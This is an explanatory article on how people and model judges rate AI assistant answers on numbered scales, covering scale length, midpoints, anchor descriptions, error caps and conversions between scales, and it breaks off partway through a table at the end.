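# Rating AI assistant answers on numbered scales: what 1 to 6 means and how raters use it

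## What a numbered rating of an AI answer is

A numbered rating of an AI answer is a judgement of its quality, expressed as one number from a fixed range. A person, called the rater, reads an AI assistant's reply to a request, compares it with some standard, and picks a number, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Companies that build assistants buy these ratings in bulk, mostly from contractors, and use them to train and compare models. Academic researchers also collect them, in smaller numbers. They often use a second language model, called a "model judge", instead of a person.

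Project Lily, a recent case, is OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox (2026) described it in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media based on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and user prompts. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The rating depends heavily on the summary, because two contractors who understand the request differently will grade the same answer against different tasks.

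The scale runs from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hard to improve meaningfully), according to a secondary news report that credits 404 Media. One of the guides that Cox quotes defines an excellent answer as one that grasps the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". But according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. If so, a 7 from Project Lily means that an attentive reader found little to improve, and an answer with an error that isn't obvious could still earn one. Tech Times UK also relays one reviewer's complaint that the rules constantly shift and often clash. If that is right, a 5 from one month may not mean the same as a 5 from the next.

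Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has people review the chats of users who allow it in their settings, and that Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, and that a few were fired for using AI to do the work.

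The critique that goes with a rating explains why the answer got that number. Two answers can both get a 3, one because it left out half of what the user wanted and the other because it contradicted itself. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human judgements, raters had to justify each overall rating in 50 to 250 words, and they ticked boxes for particular faults. One box was for answers that were out of date as of July 2024, so some of the judgements depend on when they were made.

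### What people do with the numbers

The largest use of these ratings is training AI assistants. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the chip company NVIDIA had 200 raters score answers on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. For its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), it engaged about 1,000 raters. Developers use such data to train a reward model, which learns to predict the number a rater would give an answer. They then train the assistant to write answers with high predicted ratings. The assistant therefore learns to produce whatever the raters took a high number to mean, and it learns their mistakes too.

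Researchers also use ratings to choose which answers go into a dataset. In *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, raters scored answers from 0 to 10. The researchers kept answers that scored 7 or higher for training or evaluation and excluded those that scored 4 or lower from high-quality use. *AIR* (2025) uses a model's scores of answers, from 0 to 9, to build preference data, which are records of which of two answers is better.

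Ratings are one way for a developer to find out whether a new version is better than the old one before deciding whether to release it. In its guidelines for *HelpSteer*, NVIDIA told raters that their work would help the company understand how "improvements and changes are affecting performance". Published studies use ratings for much the same purpose. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students scored six answers to each instruction from 1 to 5. Physicians have scored a chatbot's medical answers for accuracy from 1 to 6. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses a model judge, GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 5.

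When a model does the judging, people still have to check its judgments. For *Not What, But How* (2026), two annotators reviewed 150 samples per judge and marked each of the judge's labels correct or incorrect. A score such as 4 out of 5 usually can't be checked this way because no fact makes it correct, so researchers compare it with the scores people gave instead.

### Likert's scale and the single rating

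Papers in this field commonly call these numbers Likert scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, uses the term for a single 1-to-7 rating of overall quality. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses it for ratings from 1 to 5. The term comes from the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, though the technique he published in "A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes" (1932) was different from these ratings.

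Likert wanted to measure how favourable a person's attitude to a subject was. He gave the person a series of statements, each with five choices: strongly disapprove, disapprove, undecided, approve, strongly approve. (Later researchers mostly switched to degrees of agreement.) Each choice carries a number from 1 to 5, reversed for statements worded against the subject, and the person's score is the sum. The method is therefore also called "summated ratings", as in Arnold, McCroskey and Prichard's *THE LIKERT-TYPE SCALE*. With eight statements, the total can range from 8 to 40. In Likert's sense, the scale is the whole set of statements together with its total, and a single statement with its five choices is an item.

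The method works because it adds up the responses. Someone who misreads one of the eight statements changes the total by a few points out of a possible 32. The researcher can also check whether people who approve of one statement tend to approve of the others, and drop a statement that doesn't fit. A single quality rating has neither protection. If the rater misunderstood the request, the rating is wrong, and there is no second rating to reveal the mistake.

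A quality rating also differs from Likert's totals in that it describes the answer rather than the person filling in the form. For Likert, a difference between two people's totals was the finding. But when one rater gives an answer a 2 and another gives it a 5, somebody has to work out whether one of them made a mistake, whether they understood the scale differently, or whether they want different things from an assistant.

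*HelpSteer* has five ratings for each answer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Having several numbers per answer looks a little more like Likert's design, but adding them up would give an answer a higher total for being long-winded.

The loose use of the name is too common to correct and is mostly harmless, but it does harm when someone cites evidence that summed scales are reliable to defend a single rating.

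### Order and distance

A 5 is better than a 4, and a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Statisticians call a measurement ordinal when only the order is certain, as with the finishing places in a race. They call it interval when equal steps are also the same size, as on a thermometer, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Quality ratings are ordinal unless somebody shows that their steps are equal.

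The wording of real scales gives good reason to doubt that their steps are equal. *When Slower Isn't Truer* defines 0 as "completely wrong" and 1 as "extremely wrong", and two raters would probably struggle to agree on where one ends and the other begins. A 6 is for an answer that fails despite reasonable logic, and a 7 is for correct logic in redundant language. Arithmetic counts both steps as 1, although the step from 0 to 1 is close to nothing and the step from 6 to 7 separates a failed answer from a sound one.

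Which of two assistants has the higher average rating can depend on the numbers assigned to the points of the scale. Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 6, with the low points for problem performance, the middle ones for typical and the top ones for exceptional. Two assistants answer the same two questions. Assistant A gets 4 and 4, and assistant B gets 2 and 6, so they tie with an average of 4. If exceptional answers are so much better than the rest that the top point should be labeled 9 instead of 6, B averages 5.5 and wins. If instead problem answers do so much damage that the two lowest points should be −3 and −2, B averages 2 and loses. The order of the points and the raters' choices are the same in all three cases, so the ratings can't show which set of labels is right.

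Some comparisons do not have this problem. If A had scored 4 and 5 on questions where B scored 3 and 4, A would be ahead under any labels that increase with each point. A conclusion depends only on the order of the ratings if it holds under every relabelling *f* with *f*(1) < *f*(2) < … < *f*(6).

How much it matters if the steps on a scale are uneven depends on how the ratings are used. Picking the better of two answers requires only that a higher number means a better answer, and so does applying a cut-off at 7. In *HelpSteer2*, the researchers dropped samples on which raters' helpfulness scores lay more than 2 points apart, about 10% of the total. That rule assumes slightly more, because it treats a disagreement between 1 and 3 as equal to one between 3 and 5, but this is probably harmless for cleaning data. Averaging depends most on even steps. Survey methodologists have argued for decades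 over whether to average such numbers, and those in favour can point to tests in which quite uneven steps barely changed the results. Averages may still mislead when one assistant is steady and the other swings between very good and very bad answers.

### Two meanings of "anchoring"

An anchor description says what a point on the scale stands for, such as "unusable" for a 1. It should help different raters on different days use the number for the same kind of answer. The anchoring effect, a term from psychology, is the tendency of a later judgement to shift toward an earlier number or example. A rater who has just seen a colleague's 6 may give the next answer a 5 when she would otherwise have given it a 4.

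A researcher who reports "anchored ratings" may be describing a precaution or a bias. The same page of a training guide can produce both. A sample answer printed beside the description of a 5 makes the description clearer, but it may also pull the rater's next few scores towards 5.

### The same digit on different scales

Every scale in the table below includes a 4. The rows from before 2025 are there for historical context. *CDR-Bench* (2026), the only source in the table not yet mentioned, has a model judge score each of the five qualities from *HelpSteer2* separately.

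| Scale | Date | Who rates | Range | What the low and high ends stand for | Where a 4 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lily (range and ends reported second-hand) | 2026 | Contractors | 1–7 | Unusable; hard to improve meaningfully | Exact middle |
| *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* | 2026 | Model judge | 0–5 | Low quality, not helpful; high quality, very helpful | One below the top |
| *CDR-Bench* | 2026 | Model judge | 0–4 | Least and most of one quality, such as correctness | The top |
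| *When Slower Isn't Truer* | 2025 | People | 0–10 | 0 is completely wrong; 7 to 10 are high quality | An error with some reasonable information in it |
| *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* | 2025 | Model judge | 1–5 | Not informative; addresses the question by the stated criteria | One below the top |
| *AIR*, simplest prompt | 2025 | Model judge | 0–9 | No wording for any point | Just below the middle |
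| *HelpSteer*, verbosity | 2023 (history) | People | 5 points | Direct and to the point; wordy | Towards the wordy end |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 (history) | People | 1–7 | Low and high overall quality | Exact middle |

A 4 is the best possible mark in *CDR-Bench*. In *When Slower Isn't Truer* it puts the answer among the rejects.

Ratings on different scales can be converted to a common range with (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest). A 4 then becomes 1 on the scale from 0 to 4, 0.8 on 0 to 5, 0.6 on 1 to 6, 0.5 on 1 to 7 and 0.4 on 0 to 10. This corrects only for the length of the scale. A 4 on any scale from 1 to 5 converts to 0.75, even if the raters were judging different qualities. The students in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* were told to weigh fluency first, relevance second and substance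 third, so a well-written answer to the wrong question could score fairly well. The same answer should score badly in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, where the model judge compares each answer with a reference answer. The text being rated also varies. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, the judge gives a single rating to everything the assistant wrote about a question, joined together across turns if there were several, without seeing the user's messages.

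Raters can also use the same scale differently. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts gave up to five stars to descriptions of video for blind viewers, some by AI and some by people. The Italian annotator never gave five stars, even to human work, which left a four-point scale. When the annotator repeated the overall ratings, they agreed well with the earlier ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so carelessness doesn't explain the missing fifth star. The annotator may have been a severe judge or may have reserved five stars for perfection, but nobody can tell which from the ratings alone.

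The meaning of a score can change even when the scale and raters stay the same. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the model's output changed during training, and the raters' absolute scores drifted as they adjusted to the new samples. Choosing the better of two answers avoids that drift but doesn't show whether either answer is good. The InstructGPT raters first scored each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked all the answers to the prompt against each other. They were encouraged to declare a tie when two answers seemed about equal.

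## Choosing the number of points

The designer of a rating scale chooses how many points it has and whether the lowest is 0 or 1. A scale from 1 to 6 has an even number of points, so its midpoint, 3.5, is not an option. A rater who finds an answer exactly middling must choose 3 or 4. A scale from 0 to 5 also has six points and no middle one, although people often call it a five-point scale.

Researchers have argued since the 1920s over how many points a rating scale should have. In most of their experiments people rated themselves, a shop or a politician, so applying the results to AI answers takes some judgement.

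### How many points raters can use

A short scale loses information because the rater has to round. Suppose the answers are spread evenly from worst to best, and a rater divides that range into *k* equal bands, one for each point. The ratings then keep 1 − 1/*k*² of the variance in quality. Two points keep 75% of it, three keep 89%, five keep 96%, six keep 97.2% and seven keep 98%, so adding points helps much less after the first few.

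A six-point scale does worse in this calculation when all the answers are fairly good. If every answer falls in the best third of the range, as may happen when a developer compares two versions of a strong assistant, the rater can use only 5 and 6, and the ratings keep 75% of the variation among those answers. A twelve-point scale would give the rater four usable points and keep 94%, but the extra points help only if the rater can tell a 10 from an 11.

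Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, tested how well people cope with longer scales. Their 149 respondents, mostly students at the University of Leicester, each chose a shop or restaurant they knew and rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness, on each of eleven scales in random order. Ten scales had from 2 to 11 points, with words only at the ends ("very poor" and "very good"). On the other, respondents wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. Respondents also scored each scale out of 100 for how quick it was to use and how well it let them express their feelings.

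| Points on the scale | Agreement between first and second sitting (correlation) | Correlation with a separate overall rating | "Quick to use" | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
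| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Ratings agreed between sittings significantly better with six points than with two or three, and no longer scale did significantly better than six. The correlations with the overall rating rise a little down the column, but none of those differences were significant. Preston and Colman recommended 7, 9 or 10 points, partly because respondents liked them. Respondents felt that six points let them express themselves no better than five.

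In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), Leonard Simms, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, and his colleagues gave a 44-statement personality questionnaire to 1,358 undergraduates, randomly assigned to groups. Each group answered it twice, with neighbouring numbers of options (two and three, four and five, and so on up to ten and eleven), except for one group that used a slider both times. Scores were less precise with two to five options and did not improve beyond six, even with the slider. The number of options had no such effect on how well the scores matched outside criteria. In *Strongly agree* (2019), the University at Buffalo's press release about the study, Simms said "There is nothing perfect about six", but he doubted that more options would help much.

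Other studies disagree about the best number of points. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, a medical study that compared a 5-point scale with a 9-point one, cites one analysis in which 9 points were the most reliable and another in which 5 were. For patient questionnaires, *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* reports an analysis that supported using four to six options. With more than six, the analysts typically had to merge some options to make their statistical model fit.

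A longer scale can also raise reliability for a bad reason, because it leaves more room for raters' habits. If one person habitually picks extreme numbers and another avoids them, both will do so again next week, and that consistency counts as reliability even though it reveals nothing about what they rated. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a study of job-satisfaction surveys, cites Chang's (1994) finding that such habits accounted for a larger share of the variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one.

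These experiments probably understate how much information a single rating loses on a very short scale. A personality score adds up several items, so even eight yes-or-no items can produce nine different totals, while a single rating of an AI answer can take only as many values as the scale has points. For whole-number ratings of quality, two or three points look too few, and there is little evidence for preferring any one of five, six or seven.

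### Doing without a middle point

Simms preferred an even number of points before his study and thought the data supported him. He argued that people pick the middle number because they don't know, don't care or want to be done with the question, and that their choices add noise. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick calls settling for an easy response "satisficing". A rater paid by the task has a motive to do this, since a 3 out of 5 takes little thought and is hard for a supervisor to call wrong.

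People also mean different things by the middle point of a scale. *Neither agree nor disagree* (Kankaraš and Capecchi, 2024) describes an experiment by Nadler and colleagues that compared two scales. Participants given a five-point scale chose "neither" more often than participants given a four-point scale chose a separate "no opinion" option. When asked what the middle point meant, participants gave different answers, including "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure" and "neutral". A 3 out of 5 for a piece of code could likewise mean that the code is mediocre or that the rater couldn't follow it.

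The case for a middle point is that some answers are middling, and a rater without a middle point has to report a leaning they don't have. Kankaraš and Capecchi tested how much this matters with twelve personality scales, in a pilot for the OECD's international survey of adult skills. They randomly assigned 2,970 people to answer with either five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or the same options without "neither agree nor disagree". Another 1,606 people answered some of the scales in both forms.

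The five-option form had slightly higher average internal consistency, which measures how closely the items of a scale correlate with each other. It scored 0.83 against 0.82 in the first group and 0.84 against 0.82 in the second. When people who had chosen "neither" had to answer without it, more than 90% moved to plain "agree" or "disagree", which is consistent with a moderate view. The rest chose an extreme, so "neither" had probably not described their position. The middle option worked least well for questions about honesty and agreeableness, where some people may have used it to avoid an unflattering answer.

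This is modest evidence for a middle point, because the form that had one also had five options rather than four, and the extra option alone might account for the whole gain. In Preston and Colman's study, agreement between the two sittings improved with each added point from three to eight, whether the addition created a middle point or removed one.

Other researchers also favour a middle point. Mariano, Phillips and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised survey of teachers for *Examining the Inclusion of Neutral Response Categories*, and a summary of their work, *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories?* (2024), reports that the results support a neutral option in new scales. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* cites a recent meta-analysis that found higher reliability and validity for odd numbers of points. *Searching for the optimal number of response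 alternatives* reports that the marketing researcher E. P. Cox, in a 1980 review, preferred an odd number if a neutral position makes sense.

A neutral position makes sense on an agreement scale because a person can neither agree nor disagree. Quality has no such position, and the middle of a quality scale is just a level of quality, such as "adequate". On the 1 to 6 scale, 3 and 4 both stand for typical performance, so a rater who finds an answer typical only has to decide which side of typical it falls on. That seems easier than having to choose between "agree" and "disagree", but it becomes harder if somebody later decides that 4 is a pass and 3 a fail.

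The error in a rater's average depends on how they choose between 3 and 4 for middling answers. If a rater effectively picks at random for 100 exactly middling answers, their average will probably be within a tenth of a point of 3.5. If they always pick 4, the average is 4.0, and collecting more ratings won't bring it down. In Kankaraš and Capecchi's study, the people who had to give up "neither" leaned towards agreement on scales where most people's answers did.

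Rating forms can offer a separate "can't judge" box, treated as a missing rating, so that raters don't use the middle of the scale to avoid judging. This works with an odd or an even number of points.

### Where six points come from

Holistic essay marking is the most familiar precedent for a six-point quality scale. A reader gives the whole essay one mark for its overall impression instead of adding up separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. For the SAT essay of 2005 to 2016, part of an American university admissions test, two readers each gave a mark from 1 to 6, and a third stepped in if their marks were more than a point apart. Readers who mark this way often decide first whether an essay belongs in the upper or lower half of the scale, and an even number of points suits that habit. Rating an AI answer is a similar job, though the similarity doesn't prove that designers of AI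 rating scales copied essay marking.

Survey researchers can also get a six-point scale by removing the middle option from a seven-point one. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* recommends removing the middle option, "can't say true or false", as one of two fixes for the questionnaire, because respondents could not reliably tell some of the seven options apart. The other fix is to reduce the scale to five points and keep a middle option.

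### What the printed numbers do

Two scales with the same number of points and the same words at the ends can still get different ratings, because raters also read meaning into the numbers. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a 1988 survey in which 1,032 West German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The points were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for others. On the 0 to 10 version, 34% placed themselves at 5 or below. On the −5 to +5 version, only 13% placed themselves at the equivalent points, 0 or below. With both versions recoded to 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 for the first and 7.3 for the second.

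The researchers think people read "not at all successful" as an absence of success when it is beside a 0, and as outright failure when it is beside a −5. People who have had an ordinary life may accept the first description but not the second. In a second experiment, with 101 students, the shift was about as large when the students rated their parents' success as when they rated their own, which is evidence against vanity as the explanation.

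The numbers on a scale also affect how people interpret the ratings afterwards. In a third experiment, 22 students saw a man's rating of his satisfaction with his health, either a 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 or the equivalent −4 on a scale from −5 to 5. They then guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 1.0 visits for the 1 and 2.2 for the −4. The experiment was tiny, but a manager reading a table of AI ratings has to interpret other people's ratings in much the same way.

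Later studies found similar shifts. In *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, Schwarz (1994) had 299 people in Mannheim and Heidelberg rate six politicians by telephone and another 138 do so by mail. The effect appeared in both groups, so it doesn't depend on seeing the numbers in print. *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* (Tourangeau and colleagues, 2007) used two web survey experiments to test whether the colours of a scale's two ends affect ratings, and also covered numbers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), a study of model judges, reports that replacing 1 to 7 with −3 to +3 moved people's ratings towards the positive end.

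Labelling every point on a scale in words can largely prevent its numbers and colours from affecting the ratings. *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys* reports an experiment in which changing the numbers and colours at the ends of a five-point scale altered the ratings only when the points between the ends had no verbal labels. A scale from 1 to 6 should therefore be less prone to this effect if every point has a description than if only 1 and 6 do.

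Schwarz and colleagues advise numbering a scale from 0 upwards when it measures the amount of one thing, and from negative to positive when it runs between opposites. Helpfulness could fit either description, because an answer can fail to help or can do harm, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. A scale that starts at 0 seems to make "no help at all" its lowest rating, which leaves no obvious place for harmful answers. A designer who wants raters to separate unhelpful answers from harmful ones can use negative numbers or, more simply, say in the description of the lowest point that it includes harm.

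None of these experiments compared a scale that starts at 0 with an otherwise identical one that starts at 1, so there are only weaker arguments for choosing between 0–5 and 1–6. Raters may read a 0 as the mark for no answer at all. The GRE, an American graduate admissions test, uses 0 in roughly that way, giving it to essays that are off topic or merely copy the question and marking genuine attempts from 1 to 6. Starting at 1 can also confuse raters, because 1 is the top mark in some countries. German schools mark from 1 to 6 with 1 as the best, so a rater who grew up with those marks has to reverse the scale.

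### An experiment with model judges and people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales on material closer to AI answers. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, 25 from each of six existing test sets. The items included pairs of sentences to score for similarity, comments to score for toxicity, summaries, and answers to general requests. Each student scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in separate sessions about a week or more apart. Six language models scored the same items.

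The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and a constant offset between raters lowers it. The first row below gives the reliability of the twelve students' average score, and the second compares that average with the six models' average.

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the human average, all 150 items | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
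| Agreement between human and model averages, all 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Reliability of the human average, MT-Bench only | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| Agreement between human and model averages, MT-Bench only | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Over all the items, the 0–5 scale did best and 0–10 did worst, both for people and for their agreement with the models. This doesn't show that a six-point scale is best, even though 0–5 has six whole numbers, because Li and colleagues let raters use fractions. Their instructions for MT-Bench, a set of questions put to AI assistants, allowed one decimal place, which gives 51 possible scores between 0 and 5. A rater who would give 3.7 on that scale can express the same judgement as 7.4 out of 10 or 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tests whether the range of the numbers affects ratings, rather than how many separate categories a rater should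 have.

The ranking of the scales also changes with the material. On MT-Bench, the set most like ordinary assistant answers, human and model ratings agreed most closely on the 0–10 scale. With only 25 items, though, a few unusual answers could have produced that order. For summaries, the average human rating was most reliable on the 0–100 scale (0.963) and least reliable on the 0–5 scale (0.930).

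The choice of range seems to matter less than the number of raters. All the reliability figures are for the average of twelve people's ratings. The implied reliability of a single rater is much lower, at about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three scales over all the items, and 0.43, 0.42 and 0.34 on MT-Bench. For the MT-Bench answers, going from one rater to twelve raises reliability by about 0.5 on any of the scales, while a single rater's reliability differs by less than 0.1 between the best scale and the worst.

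### Converting a 4 to another scale

A rating *r* on a 1–6 scale becomes (*r* − 1)/5 on a 0–1 scale, so a 4 becomes 0.6. The same position on a scale from 1 to *m* is 1 + (*m* − 1)(*r* − 1)/5, so a 4 becomes 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 on a 1–5 scale and 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6 on a 1–7 scale.

| Rating on 1–6 | Position | Equivalent on 1–5 | Equivalent on 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
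| 3 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The formula changes the units of existing ratings, but it doesn't predict what the same raters would have given on the other scale. It can produce a 3.4, which nobody limited to whole numbers can give. Rounding doesn't solve this, since a 3 and a 4 out of 6 both become a 3 on 1–5, and no converted rating becomes a 4 on 1–7. Raters with seven points do use the 4, and some of them use it for answers they would have rated 3 or 4 out of 6.

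The top point also covers a narrower range of quality on a longer scale. If a rater divides the range into equal bands, a 6 out of 6 covers the best sixth and a 7 out of 7 only the best seventh. About one in seven answers rated 6 out of 6 would get a 6 out of 7, but the formula converts every 6 out of 6 to a 7 out of 7.

The conversion formula failed in Schwarz and colleagues' survey even though both scales had the same number of points. Ratings from −5 to +5 convert to 0 to 10 by adding 5, so people chosen at random should have given the same average on both scales after conversion. The averages differed by 0.9, or 9% of the range. On a scale from 1 to 6, a shift of that size would be nearly half a point.

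Two scales can correlate highly even if raters score consistently higher on one of them. In Preston and Colman's study, the six-point ratings correlated at 0.956 with the five-point ones and at 0.969 with the seven-point ones, so the scales put the shops and restaurants in nearly the same order. The correlations would be just as high if every rater had scored a full point higher on one of the scales. A team switching from 1–6 to 1–7 partway through a project can have the same raters score a sample of answers on both scales, some weeks apart, to see what the answers rated 4 on the old scale score on the new one.

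## Describing what each point stands for

When a scale from 1 to 6 has only numbers, two raters who agree completely about an answer can still score it differently, because each has to decide alone what a 4 means. Anchor descriptions reduce these differences by defining the points in advance.

The scale in this table is a constructed example. Its six points fall into three bands, and a rule separates the two points in each band.

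| Point | Band | Anchor description | Rule within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem | Nothing in the answer helps the user, or following it would do harm. | Give a 2 only if some part helps and following the answer would do no harm. |
| 2 | Problem | The answer fails at the main thing the user asked for, but part of it helps. | |
| 3 | Typical | The answer does the main thing, but the user has to correct or add something before using it. | Give a 4 only if the user could use the answer unchanged. |
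| 4 | Typical | The answer does everything the user asked for and is ready to use. | |
| 5 | Exceptional | The answer does all that a 4 does and adds something useful that most answers would lack. | Give a 6 only if you can't name a change that would help the user more. |
| 6 | Exceptional | The answer does all that a 5 does, and nothing worth changing comes to mind. | |

No published scale for AI answers appears to combine six points with these three bands. The nearest match is the *Comprehensive Evaluation Rubric*, a weak source because it is undated and comes from a personal web page. It runs from 0 stars ("Critically Flawed") through 3 ("Satisfactory") to 5 ("Exceptional / Perfect"). The software company Superhuman rates conversations with its AI agents on a shorter scale. Its top point is also called "Exceptional", and it means the agent did exactly what the user wanted and saved significant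 effort. On both scales, "exceptional" seems to mean that everything went right, which may be quite common. The six-point scale on which physicians have scored a chatbot's medical answers has a label for every point but covers only accuracy.

The rules within each band are needed because its two points share a name. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a model judge a scale from 1 to 10 on which 1 and 2 both mean "very poor" and 9 and 10 both mean "excellent". No wording separates the two points in a band, such as 9 and 10, so the scale defines only five levels.

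Descriptions are also hard to apply when several qualities change from one point to the next. *MONAL* (2024) gave crowdsourced raters a scale on which a 3 is useful but may read like a generic excerpt from a blog, while a 4 is direct, complete and well organised. A specific, relevant answer that stops halfway isn't complete enough for a 4, but it doesn't have the generic quality associated with a 3. The description of a 1 includes the word "incomplete", but few raters would want to score such an answer that low.

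### Four answers and a cap

Suppose a user writes, "My flight leaves at 14:10, bag drop closes an hour before that, and the airport is 50 minutes away. When do I have to leave home?" Bag drop closes at 13:10, so the user has to leave by 12:20. The four invented answers below are rated on the constructed scale.

| | Answer | Rating without a cap | Rating with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Bag drop closes at 13:10. Work back from that and allow some time for traffic." | 2 | 2 |
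| B | "By 12:20." | 4 | 4 |
| C | "By 12:20, since bag drop closes at 13:10. That leaves nothing for traffic or a queue, so 11:50 would be safer." | 5 | 5 |
| D | "Happy travels! Your bag has to be at the desk by 13:10 and the trip takes 50 minutes, so leave home by 12:50 at the latest. Have your passport and booking reference ready to save time at the counter." | 3 | 1 |

Answer D is the most fluent of the four, but a user who follows it will reach the airport at 13:40, half an hour after bag drop closes. It fits the description of a 3 because it needs only one correction, but it also fits the description of a 1 because following it would do harm. A rater who likes its friendly tone and clear working will probably choose the 3.

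A cap removes that choice. The cap used here is "An answer with an error that would defeat the user's purpose gets at most 2, whatever its merits." D therefore belongs in the problem band, and the rule within that band makes it a 1 because following it would do harm. A milder case, such as a history answer that gives the wrong year for a battle but soundly explains why the battle mattered, would stay at 2.

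D now ranks below A, even though A didn't give a time. Users who read A know they still have to do a subtraction, but D leaves them thinking it's done.

The cap can also change the result of a comparison between assistants. An assistant that always writes answers like B averages 4. One that writes answers like C half the time and like D the other half also averages 4 without the cap, but 3 with it.

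Designers put the limit in different places. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses a seven-point scale, again for a model judge, on which a "small factual slip" fits a 5 and a "clear factual or logical error" fits a 4. D would get a 4 there and A, which substantially fails the request, would probably get a 3, reversing the order above. That order suits a scale meant to test whether ways of running a model more cheaply damage its output, because the lowest two points have to cover incoherent text and endless repetition. At Superhuman, an agent that completes part of a request without making anything up scores 1, and one that makes up its entire output scores −1.

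In *TADDLE* (2026), people scored language models' peer reviews from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. A review with a significant factual error couldn't get a 4, and any score below 4 needed at least one of six defect tags. The researchers could see from the tags what was wrong, but tagging made a 3 slightly more work than a 4, which could have tempted hurried annotators to pass doubtful reviews.

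A cap has no effect if the rater misses the error. Someone who doesn't check the subtraction in D, for example, could give it a 5 for the reminder about the passport. A cap also discards information, because the capped score is the same whether the rest of the answer was excellent or worthless. Raters may still disagree about which errors are serious enough to trigger the cap, though that is a narrower question than how good the whole answer is.

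### Descriptions built from incidents

The designer of the constructed scale wrote its descriptions without testing them on anyone. Psychologists who study how organisations rate employees have a slower method, which Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall published in 1963. It produces behaviourally anchored rating scales, which describe the points with examples of what a worker did instead of adjectives such as "good".

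The designer starts by asking people who know the job to describe specific incidents in which they saw a worker do something notably effective or ineffective. This can take a very long time. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of research on rating employees, mentions a project on military officers that collected more than 3,000 incident descriptions. For AI answers, one incident might be "gave a departure time that was too late for bag drop" and another "pointed out that the user's two appointments overlapped".

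The designer then groups the incidents by the quality they illustrate, such as correctness or attention to what the user needs. A second set of people, who haven't seen the designer's grouping, sort the incidents into the same qualities. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by putting it back into the original language. The designer keeps the late departure time if eight out of ten people put it under correctness, but drops it if they split evenly between correctness and helpfulness. Designers commonly set the minimum agreement for keeping an incident between 50% and 75%.

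In the last step, people rate how good or bad each remaining incident is, and the designer keeps the incidents whose ratings are close together. This table shows made-up ratings from six people for two incidents with the same average.

| Incident | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
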